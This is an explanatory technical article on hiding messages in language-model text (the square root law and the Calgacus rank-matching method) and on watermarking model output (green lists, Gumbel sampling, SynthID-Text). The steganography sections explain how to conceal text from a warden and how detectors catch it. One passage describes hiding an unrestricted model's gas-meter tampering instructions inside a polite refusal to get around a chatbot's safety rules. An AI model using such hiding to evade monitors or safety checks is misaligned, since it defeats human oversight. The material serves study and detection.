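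Alice may instead have to start from an existing text and change only a little of it. If the innocent symbols are fair coin flips and she may change at most 10% of them, the capacity is 0.47 bits per symbol. The changes leave no statistical trace because heads and tails remain equally likely after a fair coin flip is reversed.

For other distributions, Wang and Moulin start with a code that preserves how often each symbol appears. The code might still put the symbols in a suspicious order, so Alice shuffles the positions with a secret random permutation, embeds the message, and then undoes the shuffle. If innocent symbols are independent, every order with the same counts is equally likely, and the secret shuffle makes this true of Alice's text too. However, specifying a random permutation of 1,000 positions takes a key of about 8,500 bits, while 1,000 binary symbols can carry at most 1,000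 hidden bits.

All of this requires Alice to know the innocent distribution exactly. If she believes that 40% of innocent symbols are 1s and the true figure is 41%, her text diverges from innocent text by the same small amount at every symbol, and the difference will be detectable if the text is long enough.

### Model text and human text

Ker's slides distinguish artificial covers, which are mathematical objects, from empirical covers, which come from the real world. A language model's output is an artificial cover because the model computes the probability of each possible next token. If everyone expects a text to come from that model, a sender can hide a message in it and still match the model's distribution exactly, as range coding with rotation does. The payload can then grow in proportion to the text's length.

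Human writing is an empirical cover, meaning its statistics can only be estimated from samples. *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* (2009) argues that neither the sender nor the detector knows such sources perfectly, so perfectly secure systems for complex covers will probably never exist. The paper is about digital media, but the argument applies equally to prose.

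If Alice passes off a model's text as her own writing, she is even easier to catch than the square root law suggests. Under that law, she can reduce the evidence per token by hiding less. But when a model writes the whole letter, its text differs from human text even if it contains no message. If that gap were 0.01 nats per token, a warden who knew both distributions would need about 690 tokens to recognise the letter as machine-written. To stay within the 0.02 nats of the earlier example, Alice could write only two tokens.

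The size of the gap between human and model text is hard to establish. In one direction, the divergence equals the model's average surprisal on human text, which is easy to measure, minus the entropy of human writing, which nobody knows. If a classifier can tell human text from model text, the gap is above zero, but a classifier's failure to do so doesn't show that the gap is zero.

The warden's uncertainty can help Alice. Che, Bakshi and Jaggi (2013), in *Reliable Deniable Communication*, study a sender who hides a signal in the noise of a communication line. If everyone knows the noise level exactly, she can send only on the order of √n bits. If the level is fixed but known only to lie within some range, she can send a number of bits proportional to n, because the warden may mistake her signal for a noisier line. Writing style similarly varies from person to person, so a warden with no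 earlier samples of Alice's writing may be unable to tell a small, steady oddity from her normal style, however much she writes.

Alice can use human-written text as her cover in two ways. She can lightly edit a text that a person wrote, in which case the square root law applies again. Or she can search a large stock of real letters for one whose hash, a short code computed from the text, equals her message. Wang and Moulin describe this second method as perfectly secure for any cover distribution but computationally infeasible for large sets of messages. For a 20-bit message, Alice would have to search about a million of these letters on average.

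A warden who recognises that a text is machine-written has not shown that it hides a message. Where people openly use AI to write their letters, or where the text is a chatbot's reply, text without a hidden message also follows the model's distribution.

### Hiding one text in another of the same length

Norelli and Bronstein (2025), in *LLMs can hide text in other text of the same length*, set aside formal security and study how much a plausible text can hide. Their method, Calgacus, uses a model's ranking of possible next tokens from most to least probable.

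Alice first runs the model over her secret text and notes the rank of each token, given the secret so far. She then gives the model a secret prompt on a different subject. At each step she picks the token that has the next rank on her list. In one of Norelli and Bronstein's examples, a protest against Julius Caesar's government becomes a recipe for roast boar:

| Secret text | The | current | government | has | repeatedly | failed |
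|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank | 1 | 69 | 77 | 1 | 40 | 3 |
| Visible text | How | lovely | served | with | sweet | roasted |

The recipe continues with "carrots!" and several preparation steps. Bob runs the model with the same secret prompt, finds the ranks from the recipe, and uses them to recover the protest text. With an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on a laptop, encoding and decoding took about five seconds each.

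The method works because a good model usually ranks the tokens of a sensible text near the top, so the low rank numbers in the secret lead to likely tokens in the visible text.

To measure plausibility, Norelli and Bronstein added up the log-probabilities that Llama 3 assigned to every token of a text. They cut all texts to 85 tokens, because longer texts are less probable. For comparison, they used 1,000 Reddit posts written after the model's training. They then picked three of these posts, one of average probability, one far above average and one far below, and hid each in 100 different texts.

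All the visible texts fell within the range of real posts, while random characters and random English words fell outside it. This is a weak test of secrecy, because Reddit posts vary so much in subject and style that the range is wide. On average, the visible texts were also less probable than the secrets they hid. Norelli and Bronstein found the same drop when they scored the texts with a different model, Phi-3.

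### Where the quality suffers

The probability drops because many of the 1s on Alice's list of ranks fall where the visible text has several good options, while larger ranks fall where it has only one. For example, after "Britain was invaded twice by Gaius Julius", Llama 3 gives "Caesar" a probability above 95%, but the visible text continues with "Caesar" only if the next rank on the list is 1. In an article from *The Economist* that Norelli and Bronstein analysed, only about 40% of tokens had rank 1.

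The results are often readable but odd. The recipe includes the step "pre-pound the garlic herb crêotes", and a speech in praise of Caesar includes the line "He should in no way been killed." The visible text can also be false, because the ranks come from an unrelated text and nothing in the method keeps the visible text accurate. A fluent passage that hides a chess game dates the founding of Cambridge University to 1536, more than three centuries too late.

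Secrets that the model predicts badly produce much worse text. Hiding a sonnet in Romanesco, the dialect of Rome, produced garbled text. GPT-2 was too weak to hide even ordinary English well. The first tokens of a secret also tend to have high rank numbers, because there is little context to predict them from. In a passage about a footballer, the fifth token ranked 14,474th, and the recipe meant to hide it soon went off topic. Using the ranks in reverse order helped, because the visible text could establish its subject before reaching those high ranks. A longer, more detailed prompt also helps. Norelli and Bronstein judged quality themselves from examples like these, without ratings from independent readers.

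### The rate against the entropy limit

Norelli and Bronstein say their method has "full capacity", meaning that the secret and the visible text have the same number of tokens. The method stays within the entropy limit because a meaningful secret is predictable and so contains fewer bits than its length suggests.

If the model assigns the secret an average surprisal of 3 bits per token, Alice could use the model to compress 100 tokens of it to about 300 bits. If the visible text has an entropy of 3 bits per token, range coding with rotation could hide those bits in about 100 tokens. The visible text can therefore be the same length as the secret without changing any probabilities, provided the two texts are about equally unpredictable.

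Rank matching uses one token of visible text for each token of the secret, even when the secret holds more information than that many tokens of normal text can carry. Norelli and Bronstein tried to hide a random-looking string of 32 hexadecimal digits, or 128 bits, in a recipe. The result was 17 words long and included the phrase "deep cooks souls pocket magazine pages". It carried about 7.5 bits per word, roughly twice the 3.57 bits per token that range coding carried on Llama-2-7b. At 3.57 bits per token, range coding would need about 36 tokens for the same string, and the text would read like the model's normal output.

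### What a statistical detector could still find

A warden can look for misplaced ranks by running a model over the text and grouping the tokens according to how certain the model was at each point. In ordinary model text, the model's first choice appears more often where the model is more certain, but in rank-matched text it appears about equally often at every level of certainty.

At positions where the model gives its first choice a probability of 95%, ordinary output contains that choice 95% of the time. If the secret's ranks fall at random, as Norelli and Bronstein suggest, the visible text contains it about 40% of the time. The divergence between these two rates is about 1.1 nats per position, so the warden needs about six such positions for a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000. If one token in ten is this predictable, about 60 tokens are enough, which is fewer than in the texts that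 passed the plausibility test.

The warden does not need the secret prompt for this test, since "Caesar" is the obvious next word after "Gaius Julius" in almost any context. The test should also work when people wrote the innocent text, provided that when the model assigns a word a 95% probability, people choose that word about 95% of the time.

Reading the secret is much harder than detecting it. The warden would need the prompt, and Alice can make the prompt practically impossible to guess by adding a random string to it. If he forces her to reveal it, she can give him a false prompt that decodes the visible text into a harmless message. Some false prompts produce a message about as probable as the real one, so he cannot easily tell that she lied.

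Norelli and Bronstein also describe how a company could use the method to get around a chatbot's safety rules. A user asks how to tamper with a gas meter. The company's unrestricted model writes real instructions, and the company uses a small, safe, open model to hide them in a polite refusal. The user runs the same open model at home to recover the instructions. In this version the prompt is not secret, because the company sends it to the user as the chatbot's visible reasoning. A monitor who sees the whole exchange and knows the method can therefore decode the instructions too.

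## Green-list watermarks

A watermark needs to convey only that a particular model wrote the text, although some also identify the user who asked for it. The program can therefore repeat the same faint signal at every token. The best-known method shifts the model's probabilities towards a secret set of tokens. The evidence grows with the length of the text, as it does for imperfect schemes under the square root law, but here this helps because the key-holder wants to find the signal.

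### Marking and counting

The method comes from Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*. For each new token, the program takes these steps:

1. The program hashes the preceding token, or the last few, together with a secret key. The hash looks random but always comes out the same for the same input.
2. The hash seeds a random generator, which puts a share γ of the vocabulary on a green list and the rest on a red list.
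3. The program adds a constant δ to the model's score for every green token.
4. Softmax and sampling then proceed as usual.

Softmax exponentiates the scores, so adding δ to a green token's score multiplies its odds against any red token by e^δ, which is about 7.4 at δ = 2. The lists change with the context, so a word that is green after "the" may be red after "a", and no word is favoured throughout the text.

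The detector needs the text, the tokenizer and the key, but neither the model nor the prompt. It rebuilds the list at each position and counts the green tokens. A writer who doesn't know the lists picks a green token with probability γ, so a text of T tokens should contain about γT of them, with a standard deviation of √(Tγ(1−γ)). If the text contains G green tokens, the test statistic is

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1−γ))

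The z-score is the number of standard deviations by which the green count exceeds the number expected by chance. Kirchenbauer and colleagues flag a text when z reaches 4, which gives a false-positive rate of about 3 in 100,000 under the normal approximation.

"A Watermark for Large Language Models" gives an example with γ = 0.25 and δ = 2, in which a 36-token passage contains 28 green tokens, compared with the 9 expected by chance. The paper puts the probability of this happening by chance at 6 × 10⁻¹⁴. The exact binomial probability is nearly 800 times higher, about 5 × 10⁻¹¹, because the normal approximation is poor this far into the tail. The passage is flagged as watermarked with either figure, but the approximation error could change the result for a passage near the detection threshold.

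Choosing how many preceding tokens to hash means trading the secrecy of the lists against robustness to edits. If the scheme hashes only one, an outsider could recover parts of the lists by collecting many samples and finding which tokens follow each word unusually often. If it hashes five, changing one token scrambles the lists at the next five positions, so paraphrasing damages the watermark more. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest hashing two or three for the basic scheme.

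In *Flip, Don't Shuffle*, Ceppi and Sanchez (2026) draw up the lists by deciding each token's colour separately instead of shuffling the whole vocabulary. This adds less than 1% to generation time, and detection was practically the same across eight combinations of γ and δ.

### Repeated phrases

The test treats each token's colour as independent, but a repeated phrase gets the same colour every time. Consider a 1,000-token lease, written by a person, that contains "the Tenant" 60 times. If the detector hashes one preceding token with γ = 0.25, there is a one in four chance that "Tenant" is green after "the". When it is, the lease has about 295 green tokens instead of 250, and z averages 3.3 without a watermark. Chance variation in the other tokens then raises z above 4 about a quarter of the time. The overall false-positive rate is about 6%, compared with 3 in 100,000 if the colours were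 independent.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend counting each repeated sequence only once. This also helps detection, because repeated phrases tend to be predictable and carry little of the signal. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models with Learned Foresight and Balanced Bands* (Kim, An and Han, 2026) applies the same rule during generation, so repeating a green phrase has no benefit. The method is for diffusion language models, which can fill in a token before the ones that precede it. With a strong watermark, it detected at least 96% of responses at a false-positive rate of 1%, and a language model judge scored the marked text as highly as unmarked text.

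### How long a text must be

Let g be the share of green tokens that the marked model actually produces. The average green count is then gT, and the average z is

√T × (g − γ) / √(γ(1−γ))

Setting this to 4 and solving for T gives the length needed:

T = 16γ(1−γ) / (g − γ)²

The excess g − γ is squared, so half the excess requires four times the text. For γ = 0.25:

| Green share g | Tokens for an average z of 4 | Tokens to catch 95% of marked texts |
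|---|---|---|
| 50% | 48 | 105 |
| 35% | 300 | 630 |
| 30% | 1,200 | 2,470 |

An average z of 4 is a weak standard because about half of marked texts fall below the threshold. Detecting 95% of them requires text roughly twice as long, as the last column shows. These figures treat tokens as independent, so a text whose green tokens cluster must be longer.

The nominal false-positive rate also understates the true rate for short texts. At 48 tokens and γ = 0.25, a z of 4 means 24 green tokens. The exact binomial probability of 24 or more is 1.7 in 10,000, about five times the 3 in 100,000 that the normal approximation gives. The error shrinks as texts get longer, but a platform that checks millions of short posts would notice it. *Watermarking for Byzantine Robust LLM Training* (2026) avoids the problem by computing the exact binomial probability, which is easy to do.

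### From δ to the green share

Suppose the green tokens together have probability γ before the boost. Their combined weight becomes γe^δ while the red tokens keep 1 − γ, so

g = γe^δ / (γe^δ + 1 − γ)

With γ = 0.25, a green share of 50% requires a δ of about 1.1 (e^δ = 3), and a share of 35% requires a δ of 0.48.

This formula gives an upper limit for real text. It assumes that a random quarter of the vocabulary has about a quarter of the probability, which holds when the model spreads its probability over many tokens. When one token dominates, the green list has either nearly all the probability or almost none, so the boost changes little.

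Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested news-like texts of about 200 tokens from OPT-1.3B, a small open model. At γ = 0.5 and δ = 2, the formula predicts 176 green tokens in 200, but the texts averaged 159.5. The shortfall matters more when the boost is weak. At γ = 0.25 and δ = 1, the formula predicts that nearly every text would pass the threshold, but only 73% did. Detection rose to 99% at δ = 2 and 100% at δ = 5. The test flagged none of the human texts, but about 500 per setting are too few to confirm a false-positive rate of 3 in 100,000.

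In *Beyond Heuristic Tuning*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) compared the green shares predicted by the formula with measured shares for several models, three kinds of text and a grid of settings. A straight line through the origin fitted the results with an R² of at least 0.98 in every case. Because the slope was free to vary, the fit shows that measured shares rise in proportion to predicted ones, not that they are equal.

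### What the evidence costs

The boost that helps the key-holder also pulls the text away from what the model would have written. The KL divergence between the boosted and the original distribution measures this distortion. Under the same assumption as before, it depends only on the green share:

D = g ln(g/γ) + (1 − g) ln((1 − g)/(1 − γ))

For γ = 0.25, this is 0.144 nats per token at g = 0.50, 0.025 at g = 0.35 and 0.0064 at g = 0.30. Multiplied by the lengths in the table, these come to 6.9, 7.4 and 7.7 nats per text. The total is nearly constant because, for a small boost, g − γ is about δγ(1−γ) and D is about δ²γ(1−γ)/2. Substituting both into the formula for T gives

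T ≈ 8 / D

Reaching an average z of 4 therefore requires close to 8 nats of distortion in total, however the program spreads it. A gentler watermark distorts each token less but needs more tokens to reach the same z.

In *A Unified Framework for LLM Watermarks*, Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues (2026) prove that adding a constant to the green scores yields the highest expected green share for a given KL divergence from the model's distribution. The boost multiplies the probability of every green token by the same factor, so their odds relative to one another don't change. Tests on Llama-3.1-8B, with 200-token answers to 1,000 questions, agreed with the proof.

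The result depends on measuring distortion by KL divergence. When Gloaguen and colleagues measured it by perplexity instead, other schemes had higher detection rates at the same distortion, including one they designed around perplexity. Part of that advantage comes from the measure itself, because favouring predictable tokens lowers perplexity.

### Choosing δ and γ

Raising δ can keep reducing text quality after detection has stopped improving. *WoE Wrote It?* (te Lintelo, Wu and Picek, 2026) tested δ values of 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 8. On the two models whose curves it plots, OLMoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, detection rose steeply until δ = 3 and then levelled off, while perplexity kept rising. Average scores on five benchmarks hardly changed for δ values up to 4, but at δ = 8 they fell by 2.5% on OLMoE and 7.4% on DeepSeek.

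One study trained a green-list preference into mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many small sub-networks. The preference was trained into three of these sub-networks so that it would survive theft of the model's weights, and it acts only on tokens that pass through them. Across eight such models, the test caught 92.5% of 300-token texts at a false-positive rate of 1%, and perplexity rose by 14%. These numbers don't transfer directly to the original green-list scheme, which is built differently.

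*VOW* (2026) found a similar trade-off when the boost acts during sampling. On 200-token texts from Qwen2.5-3B, with a nominal false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, a larger δ generally raised both detection and perplexity. A larger green list needed a larger δ to stay detectable, and the results were more sensitive to δ at the extreme γ values of 0.125 and 0.875.

The best value of γ is less settled. Kirchenbauer and colleagues found that a small green list (γ = 0.1) gave the highest average z for a given perplexity. Wang and colleagues instead set a limit on divergence and choose the γ and δ that detect the most watermarked texts within that limit. When two values of γ give the same divergence for the same δ, they recommend the larger value for any target detection rate above 80%.

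The two recommendations are based on different measures. The z formula divides by the spread of green counts in unwatermarked text, which is narrow when γ is small. Watermarked text has a wider spread, so some watermarked texts fall below the threshold even when the average z is high. The share of watermarked texts caught is therefore the better guide for someone running a detector. Wang and colleagues tested mostly very small models, on 50-token passages with a 5% false-positive rate, so their preferred settings may not suit long chatbot answers checked against a much stricter threshold.

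Perplexity can also miss the damage that matters most. In *Marking the Wrong Symptoms*, Rieff, Staab and colleagues (2026) tested five watermarks on medical questions, each at the weakest setting that reached 99% detection with a 1% false-positive rate. Most models chose the right answer about as often as before, but their explanations got worse. Green-list watermarks and SynthID, a scheme from Google DeepMind, both increased the number of invented medical entities and misused terms. Errors across the five schemes included a nonexistent antibiotic and "plutonium channels" in place of potassium channels.

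Perplexity rose with watermark strength on every model, but it did not track the loss of accuracy or the errors in reasoning. A language model did most of the judging, and Rieff and colleagues checked its verdicts against those of two physicians. For models that write out their reasoning before answering, watermarking only the final answer preserved the quality of the reasoning.

### Code and factual answers

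Kirchenbauer and colleagues first described a strict green-list watermark that forbids red tokens. With γ = 0.5, it needs only 16 tokens to reach z = 4, but it may prevent the model from writing "Obama" after "Barack". The softer version boosts green tokens instead, which has little effect unless the model has several plausible next tokens. It usually allows "Obama", but that token provides almost no evidence of a watermark because the model would almost always choose it anyway.

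Suppose the model gives one token a probability of 97% and spreads the other 3% over many alternatives. With γ = 0.25, the favoured token is red three times out of four. Averaging over random lists gives these results:

| Boost δ | Green share | Tokens for an average z of 4 | Probability of the favoured token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 26.5% | about 14,000 | 96.3% |
| 2 | 28.9% | about 2,000 | 94.2% |
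| 3 | 34.9% | about 310 | 88.4% |

At δ = 1.1, a text made entirely of such positions would have to be as long as one or two short book chapters, whereas open-ended text needs 48 tokens. At δ = 3 the length becomes manageable, but the model departs from its favoured token 12% of the time instead of 3%. In an essay, many of these departures would be harmless synonyms. In a program, a departure may replace a bracket or a variable name that has to match an earlier one, and in a factual answer it may replace a date.

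The benchmark results of te Lintelo and colleagues fit this pattern. At their chosen settings, average scores fell by only 0.4%, but scores on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, fell by 1.8%.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues measure how open a choice is with what they call spike entropy:

S = Σ p / (1 + cp)

The constant c depends on γ and δ. The measure S is lowest when one token has all the probability and highest when every token is equally likely. "A Watermark for Large Language Models" proves that the expected green share is at least S times the share given by the formula for g. In the OPT-1.3B test, S averaged 0.807, which guarantees an expected count of at least 142 green tokens out of 200. The detection threshold was about 128, and the actual average was higher than 142.

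The texts that escaped detection were mostly predictable. In one, which had a z-score of −1.13, the model reproduced a footballer's quotation from a news story almost word for word, with or without the watermark. Another, with a z-score of 2.40, consisted largely of dates and times in a fixed format. When Kirchenbauer and colleagues left out the quarter of texts with the lowest spike entropy, the test detected the watermark in all the rest.

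Some of this difficulty comes from marking one token at a time. *Semantic Differentiation for Tackling Challenges in Watermarking Low-Entropy Constrained Generation Outputs* (2026) points out that a model writing from left to right commits to one opening, which rules out acceptable answers that begin differently. There may be many good ways to phrase a whole sentence even when each next word is nearly certain. A scheme that generates several complete sentences and picks among them can use that freedom, but it has to generate text that it then discards.

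### Weighting tokens by entropy

The detector can also find the same watermark more reliably by skipping near-certain tokens, which add random variation to the green count but almost no evidence. Suppose a 200-token program has 40 open positions, where the green share is 50%, and 160 near-certain ones, where it stays at 25%. The average excess is 10 green tokens. Over all 200 positions, the standard deviation is 6.1, so z averages 1.6. If the detector counts only the 40 open positions, the standard deviation drops to 2.7 and z averages 3.7.

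Lu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *An Entropy-based Text Watermarking Detection Method*, replaced this all-or-nothing choice with a weight for each token that rises with its spike entropy. If token i has weight wᵢ and Gᵢ is 1 for green and 0 for red, the statistic becomes

z = Σ wᵢ(Gᵢ − γ) / √(γ(1−γ) Σ wᵢ²)

The weights do not depend on the colours, so unmarked text still scores zero on average. Lu and colleagues tested the method on Python programs generated by StarCoder, an open code model, with γ = 0.5 and δ = 2. The table shows the share of marked programs detected at a false-positive rate of 1%.

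| Detector | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| All tokens count equally | 33% | 12% |
| Low-entropy tokens left out | 46% | 41% |
| Weighted by entropy | 47% | 57% |

MBPP is another set of short programming problems. The weights made little difference on news text, where the standard test already caught 98.5% of marked samples.

Even the best detector in this comparison missed about half of the marked programs. It also has to run a language model to estimate the entropy, although one of the main attractions of green lists is that detection doesn't require one. The estimate is best with the original prompt. When Lu and colleagues replaced the MBPP prompts with a generic one, more than two-thirds of the improvement disappeared on a score that combines missed programs and false alarms. Someone who finds a program online usually doesn't know the prompt, though a teacher checking homework knows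 the assignment.

Later systems reduce the computation needed to run the model. *TextSeal* (2026), which uses a different kind of watermark, also weights tokens by entropy but estimates it with one pass of a smaller or compressed model. *Learning to Watermark* (Wang, Shu and colleagues, 2025) uses entropy in marking the text as well as in detection. A small network selects which tokens to mark, based on their entropy, the meaning of the preceding text and the share of tokens already marked. This helps avoid marking predictable words, but the detector has to repeat the selection to determine which tokens to count.

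A watermark for code can use grammar as a partial substitute for measuring entropy. In *Preserving Structure, Strengthening Signals*, Yu, Liu and Li (2026) found that names and literal values have higher average entropy than keywords, operators and brackets. Their method boosts only green tokens that the programming language allows at that point, and gives names and values a larger boost. The detector weights names and values more heavily in the same proportion. It can look up each token's role in a fixed list, so it needs neither the model nor the prompt. Yu and colleagues report that, on 200-token samples in Python, Java and Go, their method had a better trade-off between working programs and detection than the other methods they tested.

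## Watermarks that keep the model's word probabilities: Gumbel sampling and SynthID-Text

A green-list watermark raises the model's probabilities for some tokens. A program can instead leave every probability unchanged and control only the random draw, as Alice does with range coding. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working at OpenAI, proposed the best-known watermark of this kind in 2022. Most papers call it Gumbel sampling, after a probability distribution that appears in one version of the formula.

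### Choosing tokens with keyed random numbers

Lattimore (2026), in *Refined Detection for Gumbel Watermarking*, sets out the procedure. As with a green list, a hash of the secret key and the last few tokens seeds a random generator, which here produces a number U between 0 and 1 for every token in the vocabulary. For a token with probability p, the program then computes

T = −ln(U) / p

and writes the token with the smallest T. A token can win by having a high probability, a high number, or both. Here is a choice between two tokens:

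| Token | Probability | Keyed number U | T |
|---|---|---|---|
| tea | 75% | 0.40 | 1.22 |
| coffee | 25% | 0.90 | 0.42 |

Coffee wins this time. With tea's number at 0.40, coffee needs a number above about 0.74 to win.

Over all possible keys, each token wins exactly as often as its probability requires. U is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the chance that T exceeds some value t is the chance that U is below e^(−pt), which is e^(−pt) itself. Token a wins if its T equals some t and every other token's T is larger. Adding this up over all t gives

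∫ p_a e^(−p_a t) × ∏ e^(−p_b t) dt = ∫ p_a e^(−t) dt = p_a

where the product runs over all the other tokens b. The exponents combine to −t because the probabilities add up to 1. If every token in a text gets fresh random numbers, the same holds at each step, and the whole text has exactly the probability that the model gives it. This is what "distortion-free" means for a single output.

### Adding up the score

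The key-holder can recompute the numbers from the text and the key, without the model or the prompt. For each token that appears in the text, the detector looks up its number U and adds

ln(1 / (1 − U))

to a running total. Coffee's 0.90 is worth 2.30. In text without the watermark, the numbers have nothing to do with the words, and the score averages 1 per token. In marked text the winners tend to have high numbers, especially the unlikely winners. In the example, tea's number averages 0.57 when tea wins and coffee's averages 0.80 when coffee wins. The average score is 1.42.

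A text of such choices needs about 70 tokens for its average total to reach the threshold for a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000. By the earlier sample-size rule, a reader who also had the model's probabilities would need about 12 tokens. A token with a probability of 100% is chosen whatever its number is, so it scores 1 on average and provides no evidence.

In Gumbel sampling, the model's entropy determines the watermark's strength. The method has no parameter like the green list's δ, so the only way to strengthen the watermark is to make the model less predictable, for instance by raising the temperature.

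### SynthID-Text's tournament

*Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, which chooses each token by a knockout tournament. The program hashes the key with the last four tokens to get a seed, which it uses to give every token in the vocabulary a 0 or a 1 for each layer of the tournament. It then draws candidates from the model's distribution and pairs them at random. A candidate with a 1 beats a candidate with a 0, and a coin flip settles ties. The program pairs the winners again and compares their values for the next layer, repeating this until one token remains. A three-layer tournament starts with eight candidates, some of which may be the same token.

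Matches between two candidates preserve the model's distribution. If the candidates are different tokens, each is equally likely to have the better value, so averaged over all keys, the match is equivalent to picking one of the two draws at random. If they are the same token, that token wins. Matches between three candidates don't preserve the distribution. If the candidates are tea, tea and coffee, tea should win two times in three, but it wins only seven times in twelve because both copies share one value. SynthID-Text offers these larger matches as an option that makes detection easier but somewhat reduces quality.

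DeepMind's experiments mostly used 30 layers, which would require about a billion candidates for every token. A program can skip the draws and calculate their effect. Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistics-Aware Non-Distortionary LLM Watermarking*, write the new probability of a token after one layer as

q × (1 + g − μ)

where q is its probability before the layer, g is its 0 or 1, and μ is the total probability of all tokens with a 1. If coffee has a 1 and tea a 0, coffee rises from 25% to 43.75%. If the values are the other way round, it falls to 6.25%. The average of the two is 25%. If both tokens have the same value, nothing changes.

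The detector recomputes the values and takes their average over all tokens and layers. Unmarked text averages 0.5. For marked text, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *More Haste, Less Speed*, give the expected value in the first layer as

3/4 − (1/4) Σ p²

which is 0.594 for tea and coffee. It can never exceed 0.75, however many tokens the model has to choose from, and it falls to 0.5 when one token is certain.

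### The test on Gemini users

Dathathri and colleagues tested the two-candidate version on Google's Gemini chatbot. They sent a random share of users' queries to a watermarked model and an equal number to the ordinary one, and compared ratings across nearly 20 million responses. The thumbs-up rate was 0.01% higher with the watermark and the thumbs-down rate was 0.02% lower. Neither difference was statistically significant. Google went on to watermark Gemini's responses.

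This is by far the largest test of a text watermark on real users, and it rules out any large loss of perceived quality. But the rates are shares of the ratings users chose to give, so they rest on fewer than 20 million judgments. A thumbs-up also measures general satisfaction, so it would probably not reflect an occasional invented drug name, the kind of error that Rieff and colleagues found more often in medical answers marked with SynthID.

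In a smaller test, raters compared the marked and unmarked answers that Gemma 7B, an open Google model, gave to 3,000 questions. They showed no significant preference on grammar, relevance, correctness, helpfulness or overall quality. The 30-layer tournament added 0.57% to the time needed to generate each token, compared with 0.26% for Gumbel sampling.

Many large services speed up generation by having a small model draft a few tokens, which the large model then accepts or rejects. Dathathri and colleagues offer two ways to combine this with a watermark. One keeps the watermark as easy to detect but may slow generation, and the other keeps the speed but may make the watermark harder to detect.

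### What a distortion-free watermark gives up

The guarantee for a single output holds on average over keys, but a provider has to reuse the same key. An ordinary model that chooses tea 75% of the time and coffee otherwise will choose coffee about 25 times in 100 repeats of the same prompt. Gumbel sampling with a fixed key picks the same drink all 100 times, because the prompt ends in the same tokens each time and the program therefore generates the same numbers. The average over keys is still correct because a quarter of all possible keys would give coffee every time.

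The same applies to every later token, so the whole answer repeats. Fernandez, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?*, note that this can be a problem in products, where a user who presses "regenerate" expects something new. SynthID-Text still draws at random from the probabilities that the tournament leaves, so its answers can differ, but they vary less than the unwatermarked model's. Dathathri and colleagues found that SynthID-Text lost less variety than Gumbel sampling when both were equally easy to detect.

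The last few tokens can also repeat within one answer. The random numbers then repeat too and favour the same continuation as before, which can trap the model in a loop. Kuditipudi, Thickstun and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models*, found the bias clearly noticeable with prompts such as "Give me a list of 20 movies", where every line of the answer has the same format. They therefore do not count Gumbel sampling with hashed contexts as distortion-free.

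SynthID-Text handles this by leaving a token unmarked if its context has already occurred in the same response, so the whole response follows the model's distribution. It can also leave a token unmarked if its context occurred in an earlier response, which restores some of the variety between answers. However, more tokens then go unmarked, and the program has to store and search a longer history. DeepMind's standard version checks only the current response.

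Kuditipudi and colleagues replace hashing with a long list of random numbers that the provider and the detector share. Each answer starts at a random place in the list. The detector compares the text with every place, so a longer list takes more computation. It also gives unwatermarked text more chances to match by accident. With a million starting places, the test at each place has to be a million times stricter, which takes about 14 more nats of evidence.

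The list must also be very long to keep answers from using overlapping parts of it. For T answers of m tokens each, it must be much longer than m × T². For 1,000 answers of 500 tokens, that means well over 500 million numbers. A service with millions of users would need a list too long to search, so it has to accept some repetition. A monitor without the key might notice this repetition by sending the same prompt many times.

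As with green lists, counting each context only once prevents most false alarms caused by repetition. But a key may happen to give high numbers to phrases that are common in all writing, which can also cause false alarms. Fernandez and colleagues tried 50 keys for each combination of method and tokenizer and kept the one whose results on unmarked text were closest to the theoretical predictions. They then checked the false-positive rates on 1.5 million Wikipedia documents.

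### How the required length depends on entropy

Aaronson showed that a text length proportional to 1/h² is enough for his test to work, where h is the average entropy per token in nats. The average score exceeds 1 by an amount roughly proportional to h, so halving h roughly halves the excess, and detecting the smaller excess takes about four times as much text, as in the green-list test.

Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Optimal Statistical Watermarking*, proved that a distortion-free watermark can do better. They assume that every token is an independent draw from the same distribution, and that the false-positive rate α and the share of missed texts β are both below 10%. The number of tokens required is then proportional to

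(ln(1/h) / h) × (ln(1/α) + ln(1/β))

This rate holds up to a constant and a factor that depends on vocabulary size, for a detector that does not know the model. Some watermark achieves it, and none can beat it for every distribution with that entropy. The proof shows that such a watermark exists but does not give a practical way to build one.

The formula is meant for values of h well below 1. At h = 1 the logarithm is zero, and a second term in their lower bound, ln(1/α)/h, sets the requirement instead. Lattimore gives a lower bound with no unknown constant. If both error rates are at most δ, any watermark that preserves the model's probabilities at each token needs at least ln(1/(4δ))/h tokens, even if the detector knows the model.

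| Entropy per token | Earlier rate, 1/h² | Huang and colleagues' rate | Minimum tokens at error rates of 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 nat | 1 | 1 (from the second term) | 6 |
| 0.1 nats | 100 | 23 | 56 |

The two middle columns leave out constants and the factors for error rates, so they show only how the required amount of text grows. When the entropy falls to a tenth, that amount grows 100-fold under the earlier analysis and roughly 23-fold under the newer one.

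The gap is also large in practice. A choice between two tokens with probabilities of about 98% and 2% has an entropy of 0.1 nats. In text made of such choices, Aaronson's total needs an average of about 1,400 tokens to reach the threshold for a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, which is 25 times the minimum in the table.

### A test that gives more weight to unlikely tokens

Most of the evidence in that text comes from the 2% token. It appears only when its number is very high, about 0.98 on average, and unmarked text has few numbers that high. Aaronson's score gives a number of 0.98 only 3.9 points. Lattimore's test, published in March 2026, replaces the logarithm with

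1 / √(1 − U)

which gives it 7.1. A cap, which depends on the length of the text and the chosen false-positive rate, prevents one lucky number from deciding the result. With this score, the text required for a constant distribution grows at close to 1/h. Lattimore argues that no total of scores with a thinner tail can achieve this, which includes both Aaronson's score and SynthID-Text's average.

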